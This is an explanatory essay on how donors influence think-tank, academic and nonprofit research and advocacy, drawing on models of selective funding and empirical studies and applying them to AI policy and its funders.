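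The safety frameworks that AI companies publish could be an example. They set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that companies designed these frameworks internally, without public deliberation, and that the rules for when a company must act leave out harms to Black people. If legislators start from these frameworks, their laws may leave out the same harms. On the other hand, the large number of AI bills that Thierer complained about, even if many repeat each other, makes it seem unlikely that anyone fixed the limits of the debate in advance.

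Deep lobbying is difficult to test for because, from the outside, it looks much like ordinary scholarship, such as a professor studying a problem for years before anyone else cares about it. To show that lobbying narrowed the debate, a researcher would have to find a proposal that had real support early on and trace how it dropped out of discussion.

Some conservatives complain that think tanks gave up research for partisan messaging. Tevi Troy, a former official in George W. Bush's administration, made this case in *Devaluing the Think Tank* (2012). He reported that 53 percent of scholars at a sample of think tanks founded before 1960 held doctorates, against 13 percent at a sample founded after 1980. A doctorate is a poor measure of honesty, and younger institutes may hire former officials who know more about a policy than any academic does. But the figures are consistent with Rich's finding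 that many experts had come to behave like advocates. Troy also criticised conservative institutes as well as liberal ones, which makes his complaint harder to dismiss as partisan. However, Brookings scholars campaigned against the National Recovery Administration in the 1930s, so early think tanks were not quite as devoted to pure research as the complaint implies.

### What defenders say

Defenders of think tanks answer that officials would not otherwise read the research. Academic papers are long, technical and often late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Somebody has to brief committees before they vote, and most university departments do not reward their staff for doing so. This is a good answer to Medvetz, since the independent scholar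 he has in mind may never have written anything an aide could use. It is a weaker answer to Hayek, because think tanks still choose which research to present to officials.

Another reply is that donors disagree. AI safety groups have been signing up online creators to warn about the technology, which may cause trouble for super PACs with Silicon Valley money that want few restrictions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An official who hears from both camps is less likely to mistake either one's view for a consensus. But the rivalry protects only arguments with wealthy backers. If Collins is right about attention, a loud dispute between two rich camps could even leave less attention for a third argument that has no funding.

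Finally, funders can steer university research too. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he avoided AI safety partly because "I would stop getting funding" and could not support as many students. This influence on academics is as real as any that critics attribute to think tanks. Funding can also draw researchers toward a subject. Two academic researchers quoted in Transformer attributed the spread of a fashionable kind of safety research in their field partly to the fact that "Funders need grant recipients."

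Peer review is supposed to distinguish academic research from think-tank work, but it is unreliable in computer science, where some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Job security probably matters more. A tenured professor who annoys a funder loses a grant and some students, while a think-tank analyst on a project grant may lose their salary.

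## Can selective funding mislead policymakers when every study is honest?

Tenure can protect researchers from pressure to reach a particular conclusion, but a funder may not need to pressure anyone. It can publicise honest results that suit it, or pay for more work by honest researchers whose methods tend to produce such results. In simulations by philosophers of science, each strategy can leave people confident of something false.

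### Passing on only the convenient results

In 1954 a research committee set up by American cigarette companies sent a pamphlet on smoking to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The pamphlet emphasised studies that favoured the industry and questioned the rest. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a model to test whether this tactic could work on people who respond rationally to all the evidence they see.

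Researchers in the model choose between two options. They know that option A works half the time. Option B works slightly more often, but they know only that it is either a bit better or a bit worse than A. Each starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times and share the results with colleagues in their network. Everyone who sees the results updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Researchers who prefer A keep using it and learn about B only from others' results.

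The policymakers run no experiments. They start out sceptical of B and revise their beliefs using results from some or all of the researchers. A propagandist who wants them to prefer A can see every result, and passes on the ones in which B did badly. The propagandist never alters a result and has no influence on the researchers. Even so, in many of the simulations every researcher became more than 99 percent sure that B was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that it wasn't.

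### A worked example

Suppose an existing type of safety audit finds half of the flaws that testers plant in AI systems. A new type finds 60 percent, but nobody knows yet whether the figure is 60 or 40 percent. A hundred teams each try the new audit on 10 planted flaws. An AI company that would rather avoid the new audit sends an official every study in which the audit found fewer than five.

By chance, about 17 of the 100 studies will come out this way. To see how far they should move the official, we can compare how probable each result is under the two hypotheses. This comparison is the likelihood ratio. For a study that found *s* flaws and missed *f*, the ratio in favour of the truth is

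(0.6/0.4)^(*s* − *f*) = 1.5^(*s* − *f*)

A study that found six flaws and missed four favours the truth by 1.5^2, or 2.25 to 1. A study that found only four of the ten favours the falsehood by the same ratio, and one that found fewer favours it more strongly.

| Flaws found, out of 10 | Expected number of studies, out of 100 | Odds by which one such study favours the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1 | 2.25 to 1 |
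| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 11.4 to 1 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.2 | At least 25.6 to 1 |

Because the studies are independent, their ratios multiply. Across the company's 17 or so studies, misses outnumber finds by 47 on average, so the combined ratio is 1.5^47, or nearly 190 million. An official who began undecided and saw only these studies would think the odds were about 190 million to 1 that the new audit was worse than the old one.

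On average, a randomly drawn study finds six flaws and misses four, a surplus of two, so the official would need about 24 such studies to return to even odds. An official who also heard directly from 20 of the teams would still favour the falsehood by about 17 to 1, while one who heard from 30 would favour the truth by almost 200 to 1. Policymakers in the simulations also did better when they listened to more researchers.

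This arithmetic, like the main version of the model, counts a study twice if the official receives it from both the team and the company. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. They also ran a version without double counting, which weakened the propagandist but gave broadly similar results.

Larger studies would give the company far fewer misleading results to send. If each team tried the audit on 100 flaws, only about 2 percent of studies would find fewer than 50, so the company would have about two to send. If both found 48, together they would favour the falsehood by 26 to 1. One typical study, with 60 found, would favour the truth by more than 3,000 to 1. Larger studies would help even if the total amount of data stayed the same. Ten studies of 100 flaws use the same 1,000 trials as a hundred studies of 10, but there is an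 84 percent chance that none of the ten would mislead. This is a good reason for public funders to pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones.

A propagandist who runs experiments has the opposite incentive. With enough money for 1,000 trials of the new audit, the company could call each trial a separate study and publish only the 400 or so failures. But Weatherall and colleagues found that passing on other people's results often works better than producing new ones, especially when many researchers are working on a hard problem. It is also cheaper and harder to detect. Adding researchers can make matters worse, because officials who only have time to hear from five will still hear from five, while the propagandist has more stray results to choose from.

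Well-meaning people can cause a milder version of this effect. In another simulation, a journalist gave policymakers one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist shared every result.

### Paying researchers whose methods already suit

In the first model, the researchers end up right and only the policymakers go wrong. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how funding could mislead the researchers too. Their example is a class of drugs that suppress an irregular heartbeat. Most heart attacks are preceded by an irregular heartbeat, so some cardiologists in the 1970s thought these drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and tested whether patients lived longer, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the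 heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

Drug companies funded the faster method, and researchers who used it published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. The method became standard, even among researchers without company money. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Estimates of the deaths the drugs caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

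Holman and Bruner emphasise that Morganroth held the same views before and after taking industry money. His case shows the selection effect in a harmful form. But Winkle's case suggests that steering may also have played some part. Companies cancelled his contracts when he noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous tests, and that could have deterred other researchers from running similar tests.

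To rule out any such pressure, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whose beliefs and choices funding could not affect. In the simulation, the drug works 45 percent of the time and doing nothing works 50 percent, but each researcher's method has its own bias, so some of them honestly record the drug as the better treatment. A company finds the researchers whose methods favor the drug enough and pays for them to run extra trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies a colleague's method. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

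Suppose each of the 20 scientists runs 75 trials a round, and five use a method that makes the drug look better than it is. Those five produce 25 percent of the data. If the company pays each of them to run another 100 trials, their share rises to 44 percent, and so does the chance that a newcomer learns their method. Suppose a government agency then rewards productivity by funding 50 extra trials for each scientist who runs more than 75. Only the five qualify, and their share reaches half, even though nobody has changed their mind or done anything dishonest.

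In the full simulations, company funding made the group less likely to settle on the right treatment, and adding a public funder that chose applicants on merit reduced the likelihood further. A public funder did help if it ignored company-funded work when judging applicants. Varied methods made the group less accurate even without a company. The company's influence also depended on this variation, because if all the researchers had used the same methods, it would have gained nothing by choosing some over others.

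The company in this model knows every researcher's bias in advance, which no real funder does. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) instead modeled a funder that learns from results as they come in, and that funder could still disrupt the consensus. They also doubt that a public agency could tell which work companies had paid for. In their simulations, giving out some grants at random counteracted the bias. Random grants would require donors to give up control over what they support, and many would presumably refuse.

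Regulators can also narrow the choice of methods. Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that drug approval rules limit selective funding in this way. If a regulator insists on survival data, a company gains little by funding researchers who measure heartbeats. AI policy has few such rules, so a think tank can usually choose whether to measure a proposed law by its compliance costs or by the accidents it might prevent.

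*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that selective funding also happens outside medicine. It examined 295 papers in leading journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 21 percent of authors had such a tie, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company support. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention on average, including in policy documents. They were more common in research on why people share misinformation than in research on how platforms work.

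All of this fits Holman and Bruner's model, but other explanations fit too. The companies control much of the data, and they may seek out the best-known researchers. The paper also compares topics, and a study of users can still reach conclusions a company dislikes.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much a choice of method can matter. In one study of the benefits of Facebook, Meta's researchers accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1, a lenient standard. A later collaboration on the 2020 US election found that people who left the platform were 2.6 percent less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a *p*-value of 0.015. A correction for testing many outcomes raised the *p*-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as insignificant, though it would have passed the lenient standard. Such corrections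 are good practice, so the difference may be innocent. Still, a company that could choose between researchers with these two habits would have a reason to prefer the lenient ones for studying benefits and the stricter ones for studying harms.

### When to discount a funded argument

Rejecting a claim solely because of who paid for it is still a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy. If a company's lawyer points out that a bill never defines "auditor", a congressional aide can open the bill and check. The company's money may explain why the lawyer looked for the omission, but it doesn't affect whether the omission is there. A mathematical proof can likewise be checked step by step, regardless of who funded it.

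A summary of the evidence is different, because an aide can't test it just by reading it carefully. An aide who carefully read all 17 of the company's audit studies would find no fault in any of them. The source is relevant here because it helps the aide work out how the studies were chosen.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they chose those three flips before seeing any results, the report favours the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If they report every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the same report favours the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1.

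An aide can therefore test a report by asking how likely it would have been to arrive if its conclusion were false. Suppose a rich trade association could commission a persuasive report against audits 95 percent of the time if audits were a bad idea, and 90 percent of the time if they were a good one. Its report should multiply the aide's odds that audits are a bad idea by only 1.06. A scholar with no stake in the matter might write such a report 60 percent of the time if audits were a bad idea and 20 percent of the time if they were a good one, so the scholar's report should triple those odds. Any fact the aide can check still counts in full, whether the association or the scholar supplied it.

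Industry scientists sometimes take such discounting as an insult. Holman and Bruner quote three who call it "completely irrational", because scientists in companies and universities have the same training and often the same mentors. That is a fair answer to an accusation of dishonesty, but it doesn't address selection. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews of medical research in which company-sponsored studies favoured their sponsors more often than independent studies did, although the sponsored studies' methods were at least as good. Checking each study's quality would not have revealed the pattern.

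People can also discount evidence too much. The Read the Sequences essay warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who knows a dispute well has probably heard the best arguments for their own side, so they have little reason to assume the other side is hiding a decisive one. Weatherall and colleagues add that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised. That could easily happen in AI policy if company researchers and safety advocates wrote off each other's studies.

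*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote an article urging a high standard of evidence for far-reaching AI rules had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. Those affiliations are a good reason to look for what the article leaves out, but the article's argument may still be right. The paper also compares a 2024 letter from members of Congress about an AI bill with a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco to show how alike they sound, but the resemblance is not evidence about AI. The paper's better argument is about the proposal itself: if governments wait for evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything, they may never get the evidence.

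### How well the models fit AI policy

The policymakers in the first model naively treat the propagandist's studies as a random sample. An official who knew that 100 teams had tested the audit, and that the company would forward every bad result, could infer that the 83 missing studies had each found at least five flaws. A study is 2.3 times as likely to find that many if the new audit is the better one, so the 83 easily outweigh the 17 that the company forwarded. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) reached a similar conclusion about verifiable information. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows the subject and each party's interests may get all the relevant facts even without competing advocates. But an aide seldom knows how many studies exist, let alone how many a think tank began and dropped. Links between companies and nonprofits may also be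 hidden, and even when they are disclosed, people may not discount the research enough.

The model also has only one propagandist. Suppose a group that supports the new audit sends the official the 63 or so studies in which the audit found more than five flaws. The official would then have all the useful evidence, since the remaining 20 studies favour neither side. Even a poor group would need the official to read only about 12 of its 63 studies to cancel the company's 17, because results that favour the truth are more common and, on average, stronger. So rivalry helps considerably when the question has an answer and both sides can be heard. Milgrom and Roberts are more cautious, finding that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated decision-maker, though sharply opposed interests can help.

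Rival funders may also neglect the same question. An essay in Zócalo Public Square recounts how the sugar industry paid Harvard doctors in the 1960s for a review that blamed heart disease on fat more than sugar, which the doctors already believed. John Yudkin, the leading scientist on the other side, had funding from the dairy and egg industries. Neither side's sponsors had much reason to pay for a study that might blame both fat and sugar.

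In both models, the funder favors the wrong conclusion. A foundation that forwarded only the studies in which the new audit did well would bring officials to the truth faster, although it would make them overconfident. We therefore can't use a simulation to identify which real funder is misleading people. Philanthropists can fund selectively, just as companies can. A foundation that fears catastrophe can back researchers who search AI models for dangerous abilities, while a company can back economists who estimate what safety rules would cost.

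The assumption that trials can settle the question is the hardest to carry over to AI. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is "not meaningful" because there are no past cases to learn from. If they are right, more studies won't bring researchers to a consensus on that probability, and there is no agreed truth for a funder to lead officials away from.

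A short safety record may not reveal the risk of a rare disaster, even when the probability is meaningful. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had a 5 percent chance of disaster, there would still be a 63 percent chance of nine safe flights. Someone who reported all nine results to officials could have given them false confidence.

Many disputes about AI rules are also partly about values. Two officials could agree that a rule would slightly reduce the risk of catastrophe and delay some new medicines by a year, and still disagree about whether to adopt it. The models apply to the narrower questions within these disputes, such as how many planted flaws an audit finds or whether a chatbot helps a novice carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure.

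## Do donors change what nonprofits say?

The philosophers who built these models chose how much influence a funder would have, but researchers who study real nonprofits have to estimate it. Selection and steering usually look the same to an outsider, because in both cases a company gives money to a nonprofit and the nonprofit agrees with the company. The best evidence comes from outside AI, and the most useful records show when each grant arrived as well as who received it.

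### Grants and comments on federal rules

US agencies must publish most proposed rules for public comment, usually for 30 to 60 days, and discuss the comments when they issue the final rule. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax returns of corporate foundations, the charities through which many large companies make grants. Their data cover 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that received at least one corporate grant and commented at least once.

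Of all possible company-nonprofit pairs, about 175 in 100,000 commented on the same rule in a given year. The table shows how much higher this rate was when the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Extra pairs per 100,000 after a recent grant |
|---|---|
| The year only | 1,167 |
| The year, and each company's and nonprofit's usual level of activity | 727 |
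| The year, and each pair's own average | 133 |
| Each pair's average, and how active both were that year | 80 |

The headline increase of 76 percent comes from the third row (133 is 76 percent of 175). In the strictest comparison, the increase is 46 percent, with a margin of error from about 5 to 86 percent.

Nearly nine-tenths of the raw difference disappears when each donor and nonprofit pair is compared only with itself, across funded and unfunded years. Most of the raw difference probably reflects selection, since a drug company gives to health charities and both would comment on health rules anyway. But this adjustment may also remove some of the donors' influence. A nonprofit that takes a grant and sides with its donor every year has no unfunded years to compare, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

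A general similarity of interests explains the timing less well. In the strictest comparison, a grant made in the year after a comment had no association with it, which also counts against the idea that companies reward helpful nonprofits afterwards. But large companies keep staff in Washington to watch the agencies, so a company could see a rule coming and quickly fund a nonprofit that already shared its view.

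Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation", meaning that the grant pays for a comment the nonprofit wanted to write but couldn't afford. They contrast it with "comments-for-sale", in which the nonprofit changes its position for money. Facilitation is a selection effect, but it can still mislead an official who doesn't know about the grant and counts the nonprofit as an independent voice. The link between grants and comments was stronger in industries dominated by a few firms, as one would expect from Olson's arithmetic.

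Donors may influence think tanks less than they influence other nonprofits. Research and policy organisations commented more often than average, but a grant seemed to make less difference to whether they commented. The evidence for this difference is marginal at best. A smaller effect would make sense because think tanks already pay people to track new rules, whereas a homeless shelter, for example, usually needs a reason to follow a telecoms merger.

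### From the same rule to the same argument

A nonprofit can comment on the same rule as its donor without taking the donor's side, so the researchers also compared wording. They converted each comment into a list of numbers based on its vocabulary, giving rare words more weight, and measured how closely two lists matched. After a recent grant, the comments of a donor and a nonprofit were more similar than usual for that pair, by about 6 percent of a standard deviation. On a bell curve, this would move an average pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. If grants had no effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 8 percent of the time, so the result misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

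The software also scored how negative each comment sounded. Grants had no consistent relationship with how closely a company's tone matched a nonprofit's. Bertrand and colleagues take this as reassurance that companies weren't funding opponents who used the same vocabulary. It also fits poorly with the comments-for-sale view, because a nonprofit that switched to its donor's side would presumably sound more like its donor. But the test may be too crude to support either conclusion, since it relied on a list of negative words meant for financial documents.

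Influence can also run from the nonprofit to the company. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for better access to housing and credit for minorities. The next year, both objected to a rule that would have made lenders keep part of the risk on many mortgages, and both warned that it would shut out borrowers. The institute told Chicago Booth's *Lobbying’s Secret Frontier* that funding had never influenced its advocacy. It regards it as a success when banks' comments resemble its own recommendations. The institute has an interest in giving this answer, but a similarity score between comments can't disprove it.

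Internal documents and candid officials can show that a donor steered what a nonprofit said. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, when the utility's donations doubled, the branch copied comments word for word from the utility's lobbying materials and filed them with the state regulator. Its director later said that the branch had to support the utilities' position if it wanted the money. This was clearly steering, but we can't estimate how common steering is from the cases Bertrand and colleagues collected, because they drew them from lawsuits and investigative reporting, which seldom cover grants that changed nothing.

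To see whether funded groups argued differently, the sociologist Justin Farrell (2015) collected everything that organisations opposed to mainstream climate science had published about climate change from 1993 to 2013, 40,785 texts in all. DeSmog reports that 84 of the 164 organisations had taken money from ExxonMobil or from foundations linked to the Koch brothers, billionaires with large oil and gas interests. Farrell used a computer to sort the texts into themes. Some themes became more prominent among the funded groups, including the claims that climate change is a natural cycle and that carbon dioxide is beneficial.

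This shows that funded and unfunded groups made different arguments, but not that money changed anyone's argument. ExxonMobil and the Kochs may have chosen groups that already favoured these themes or were good at spreading them. Many of the organisations also had other corporate donors, as Farrell notes, so some "unfunded" groups probably had company money too, which would tend to make the measured difference too small. Since every organisation in the sample already rejected mainstream climate science, the study couldn't show whether money had created any sceptics.

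Later researchers have struggled to improve on the earlier evidence. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* describes that evidence as a correlation and tries to link particular claims to particular donors. Gaps in the funding records left only 14 observations, far too few to separate the donors' influence from their choice of whom to fund.

### What recipients leave unsaid

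Text analysis is of little use when a grant leads a nonprofit to keep quiet. Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states and cities, then stopped in 2010. It had received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the year before. The charity may have had other reasons for stopping, but researchers would have had no later statements on the taxes to compare with the companies'.

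*Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, by the political scientists Egeland and Pelopidas, describes their study of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and security. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear weapons, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or both. Funding from donors who want to abolish the weapons was tiny by comparison.

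Most of the analysts interviewed admitted to censoring themselves, by softening an argument or avoiding a topic that might offend a current or future funder. Several feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare donors away. Direct censorship was rare, but one analyst lost a project after a major funder intervened. A grant manager at a company involved in nuclear weapons said of its grant recipients, "I'm not that interested in the research and analysis they produce," but hoped they would hesitate before saying anything that might harm the company.

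These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the people who made them. But they are a poor guide to how common self-censorship is, since analysts with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. A bigger problem is that every think tank in the sample had the kind of funding the researchers were worried about, so there was no comparison group without it. Analysts who depend on money from disarmament campaigners might censor themselves just as often. Most of the think tanks also didn't disclose the size of the donations they received, and some got only a small part of their budgets from these sources.

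The academic version of the study, *No such thing as a free donation?*, concludes that such funding "has real effects on intellectual freedom". The interviews support that, though they can't show how far the think tanks' conclusions would have differed with other donors. The headline of Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) fits the funding survey well, but while a conflict of interest is a reason to expect bias, it doesn't show that a think tank's work is biased.

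Egeland and Pelopidas think that donors' choice of whom to fund matters more than either kind of censorship. That is mainly a selection effect, but it can lead to steering. An analyst who sees which institutes prosper can work out which proposals to drop without being told by a donor. This steering would be almost impossible to detect in a study of grants and dates, because the analyst might change course before applying for any money.

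University researchers who depend on grants have the same incentive. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Lawyers usually ran the tobacco industry's research programme, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was dangerous. The programme also paid for plenty of good science on other subjects, which the industry presented to juries as proof of its social responsibility.

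For the technology side, they searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, 19 (58 percent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Another 16 had funding that couldn't be traced, so the share among all 49 could have been anywhere from 39 to 71 percent. When past jobs, internships and student funding were included, 32 of the 33 had ties to a large technology company. The data stop in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so these figures are out of date.

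Those numbers are high, but they aren't evidence that companies singled out their critics for grants. Among all the AI professors with known funding, 48 of 83 had received company money, which is also 58 percent. More importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla didn't test whether professors with company money reached different conclusions from those without it.

The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its tobacco analogy. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it's harder to trace damage to a recommendation algorithm than to a cigarette. Researchers may also need a company's cooperation to study its systems. Lawsuits exposed what tobacco executives intended, but no comparable set of documents exists for technology companies, so the paper doesn't accuse them of deliberately manipulating academics. One stated reason for the analogy is to provoke a "negative gut reaction"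 that would make readers take conflicts of interest seriously. It may have had that effect, but disgust at tobacco companies isn't evidence about a computer scientist's research.

### What donors get for their money

Donors' motives are sometimes easier to study than recipients' opinions. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2019) tracked corporate foundations' grants to charities in each congressional district. It found that grants rose when the local representative joined a committee that mattered to the company, and fell for a while when the representative left Congress. Companies' campaign contributions followed the same pattern. A charity was also more than four times as likely to get a grant if a politician sat on its board.

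The study estimates that about 7 percent of corporate charitable giving is political, which would have been $1.2 billion in 2014. This assumes that all campaign contributions are political and that a legislator's committee seat makes charitable and campaign giving more useful to a company by the same proportion. If a seat raised the value of campaign contributions twice as much, the figure would be about 13 percent. On either estimate, most corporate charity doesn't appear to be political. The study doesn't measure what legislators did in return or whether the charities changed what they said.

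*Hall of Mirrors* comes closer to measuring influence on agencies. When a company's recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comment, by 16 percent of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company 33 percent more often, but the pattern is much weaker across all agencies.

It's not clear that the grantees caused this extra attention. A company that cares a lot about a rule will probably write a better comment and call on more allies. Adjusting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency didn't change the result, but those records don't break down spending by rule. An agency may also discuss an argument at length to reject it. So Bertrand and colleagues are right to claim only that the company seems to get more attention.

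Unlikely allies appear to help a bill in Congress. Chicago Booth describes a study by Geoff Lorenz of about 4,700 bills. The variety of interests behind a bill was a better predictor of whether a committee would consider it than lobbying spending or the number of groups involved. Officials may reasonably take agreement between a bank and a civil rights group as a sign of broad support, which gives the bank a reason to fund the civil rights group.

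### Why the richer side often loses

The side with more money does not necessarily win, even if grants produce more comments and comments attract attention. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 randomly chosen issues on which people were lobbying the federal government, and found that 60 percent of campaigns failed to change policy. The project involved more than 300 interviews and data on over 1,200 organisations. An earlier paper from the project, *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), reports that rich organisations were no more likely than poor ones to be on the winning side.

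One of the issues was a 3 percent tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish it, including large telecoms companies, and nobody organised to defend it. The House voted for repeal in 2000 with only two members against, but the Senate had other priorities. Supporters attached the repeal to a spending bill at the last minute, and the president vetoed the bill over unrelated matters. By the next session the budget surplus had gone, and what Kingdon calls the policy window had closed.

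This finding is compatible with *Hall of Mirrors* because rich organisations often oppose one another. Suppose each side of an issue has ten sympathetic nonprofits, each with a 20 percent chance of commenting without a grant and a 60 percent chance with one. If neither side gives grants, officials can expect two comments from each side. If both sides do, officials can expect six from each. The grants triple the number of comments but leave the two sides even, so a study of who won would find no effect of money. If only one side gives grants, officials can expect six comments from that side and two from the other. Leech and colleagues found that money was usually spread fairly evenly between the two sides, partly because poorer citizen groups often allied themselves with businesses.

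Campaigners also spend more when they expect a hard fight. A trade association that is about to lose may double its budget and lose anyway, which makes spending look useless even if it improved the odds. Many rich groups are also defending laws that already suit them. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," Baumgartner says in AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block Change*. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, some of whom worked on the same project, add that businesses can do well when they face no opposition, or opponents who can't afford to fight every battle.

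The choice of issues may matter most for agenda-setting. The researchers sampled from issues on which somebody was already lobbying, so a problem that nobody could afford to raise could not enter the sample. Money could have strongly influenced which issues were available to sample, and the study would not have detected it.

The study also covered only four years. The Progressive Policy Institute points out that policy had changed on significantly more of the issues after four years than after two, and suggests that a longer study might have found that most campaigns succeed. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have gone back to the 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the sides that won then are still winning.

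Studies using other methods find that the rich have more influence. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the Baumgartner result with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that federal policy tracks the preferences of affluent Americans and business groups much more closely than those of average citizens. Both results can be true, because lobbying budgets may do little to predict which well-funded group wins a particular dispute, even if people without money rarely get their concerns debated at all.

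### Applying these methods to AI policy groups

A study modeled on *Hall of Mirrors* could test whether nonprofits become more likely to comment on AI rules after a grant from an AI company's foundation. It would miss money that companies and their executives give directly, and it would be hard to apply to philanthropists, because the donor must file comments too. Similar wording between a donor's comments and a nonprofit's is also weaker evidence of influence than it was in 2016, because unconnected groups may now draft their comments with the same few language models. The method in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* could test whether AI companies give more to charities in a legislator's district after the legislator joins a committee that writes AI law, but a gift to a local food bank wouldn't show whether a think tank's report is sincere.

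Interviews are the best way to find out what AI policy staff have decided not to write. To avoid the gap in the nuclear study, an interviewer would need to ask the same questions at groups funded by companies, by philanthropists and by governments. Former employees would probably be the most candid. Even then, the interviews would show that self-censorship happens and what people leave out, but would be a much less reliable guide to how often it happens.

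Farrell's method could show whether AI groups with company money stress different themes from those with philanthropic money. To show that a group's themes changed after it was funded, a researcher would need its writing from before its first grant, and a group that has had the same main donor since it opened has none. A survey of researchers' funding, like Abdalla and Abdalla's, would be simpler, but would show only how many people have a reason to be careful about what they say. A random sample of AI lobbying fights could test whether the better-funded side tends to win, but it would omit any problem that no lobbyist had taken up.

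The most informative event might be a sudden loss of funding unrelated to the recipients' views. The bankruptcy of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in 2022 came close. A researcher could compare what his foundation's grantees published before and after the collapse with the work of similar groups that kept their donors. If the grantees published less but argued the same things, the money had probably amplified views they already held. If their arguments also changed, that would suggest the money had influenced what they said. The comparison would be imperfect, because the scandal itself gave grantees reasons to change their message, and some may have replaced Bankman-Fried with a donor who held similar opinions.

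## Who pays for AI policy research and advocacy?

Public records of who funds AI policy work are uneven. Large foundations publish many of their grants, and companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying, but most think tanks can keep their donors' names private. This makes it harder to compare groups that lost a donor with groups that kept theirs.

### Donors who fear a catastrophe

The largest known donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and recruiting people to the field. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its stated reason is that AI could transform society within a few years and "the world isn't ready for it".

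The biggest grants Coefficient Giving describes pay for technical work. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that will research how to make AI systems do what people intend, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that can't be trusted. Its $68 million over three years for Epoch AI is closer to policy, because Epoch publishes data on how fast AI is advancing. Coefficient Giving also funds policy work, including past grants to Horizon, RAND and CSET, and recently hired someone to lead that work in Washington. But it doesn't say how much of the $1 billion will go to policy.

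Estimates of donors' giving in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, add up to about $550 million for 2025, roughly 70 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. The much smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the 2025 round, on which twelve people advised Tallinn, at $34.9 million. Tallinn wants governments to restrict AI, and the bulletin lists "speed limits", liability laws and off-switches among his priorities.

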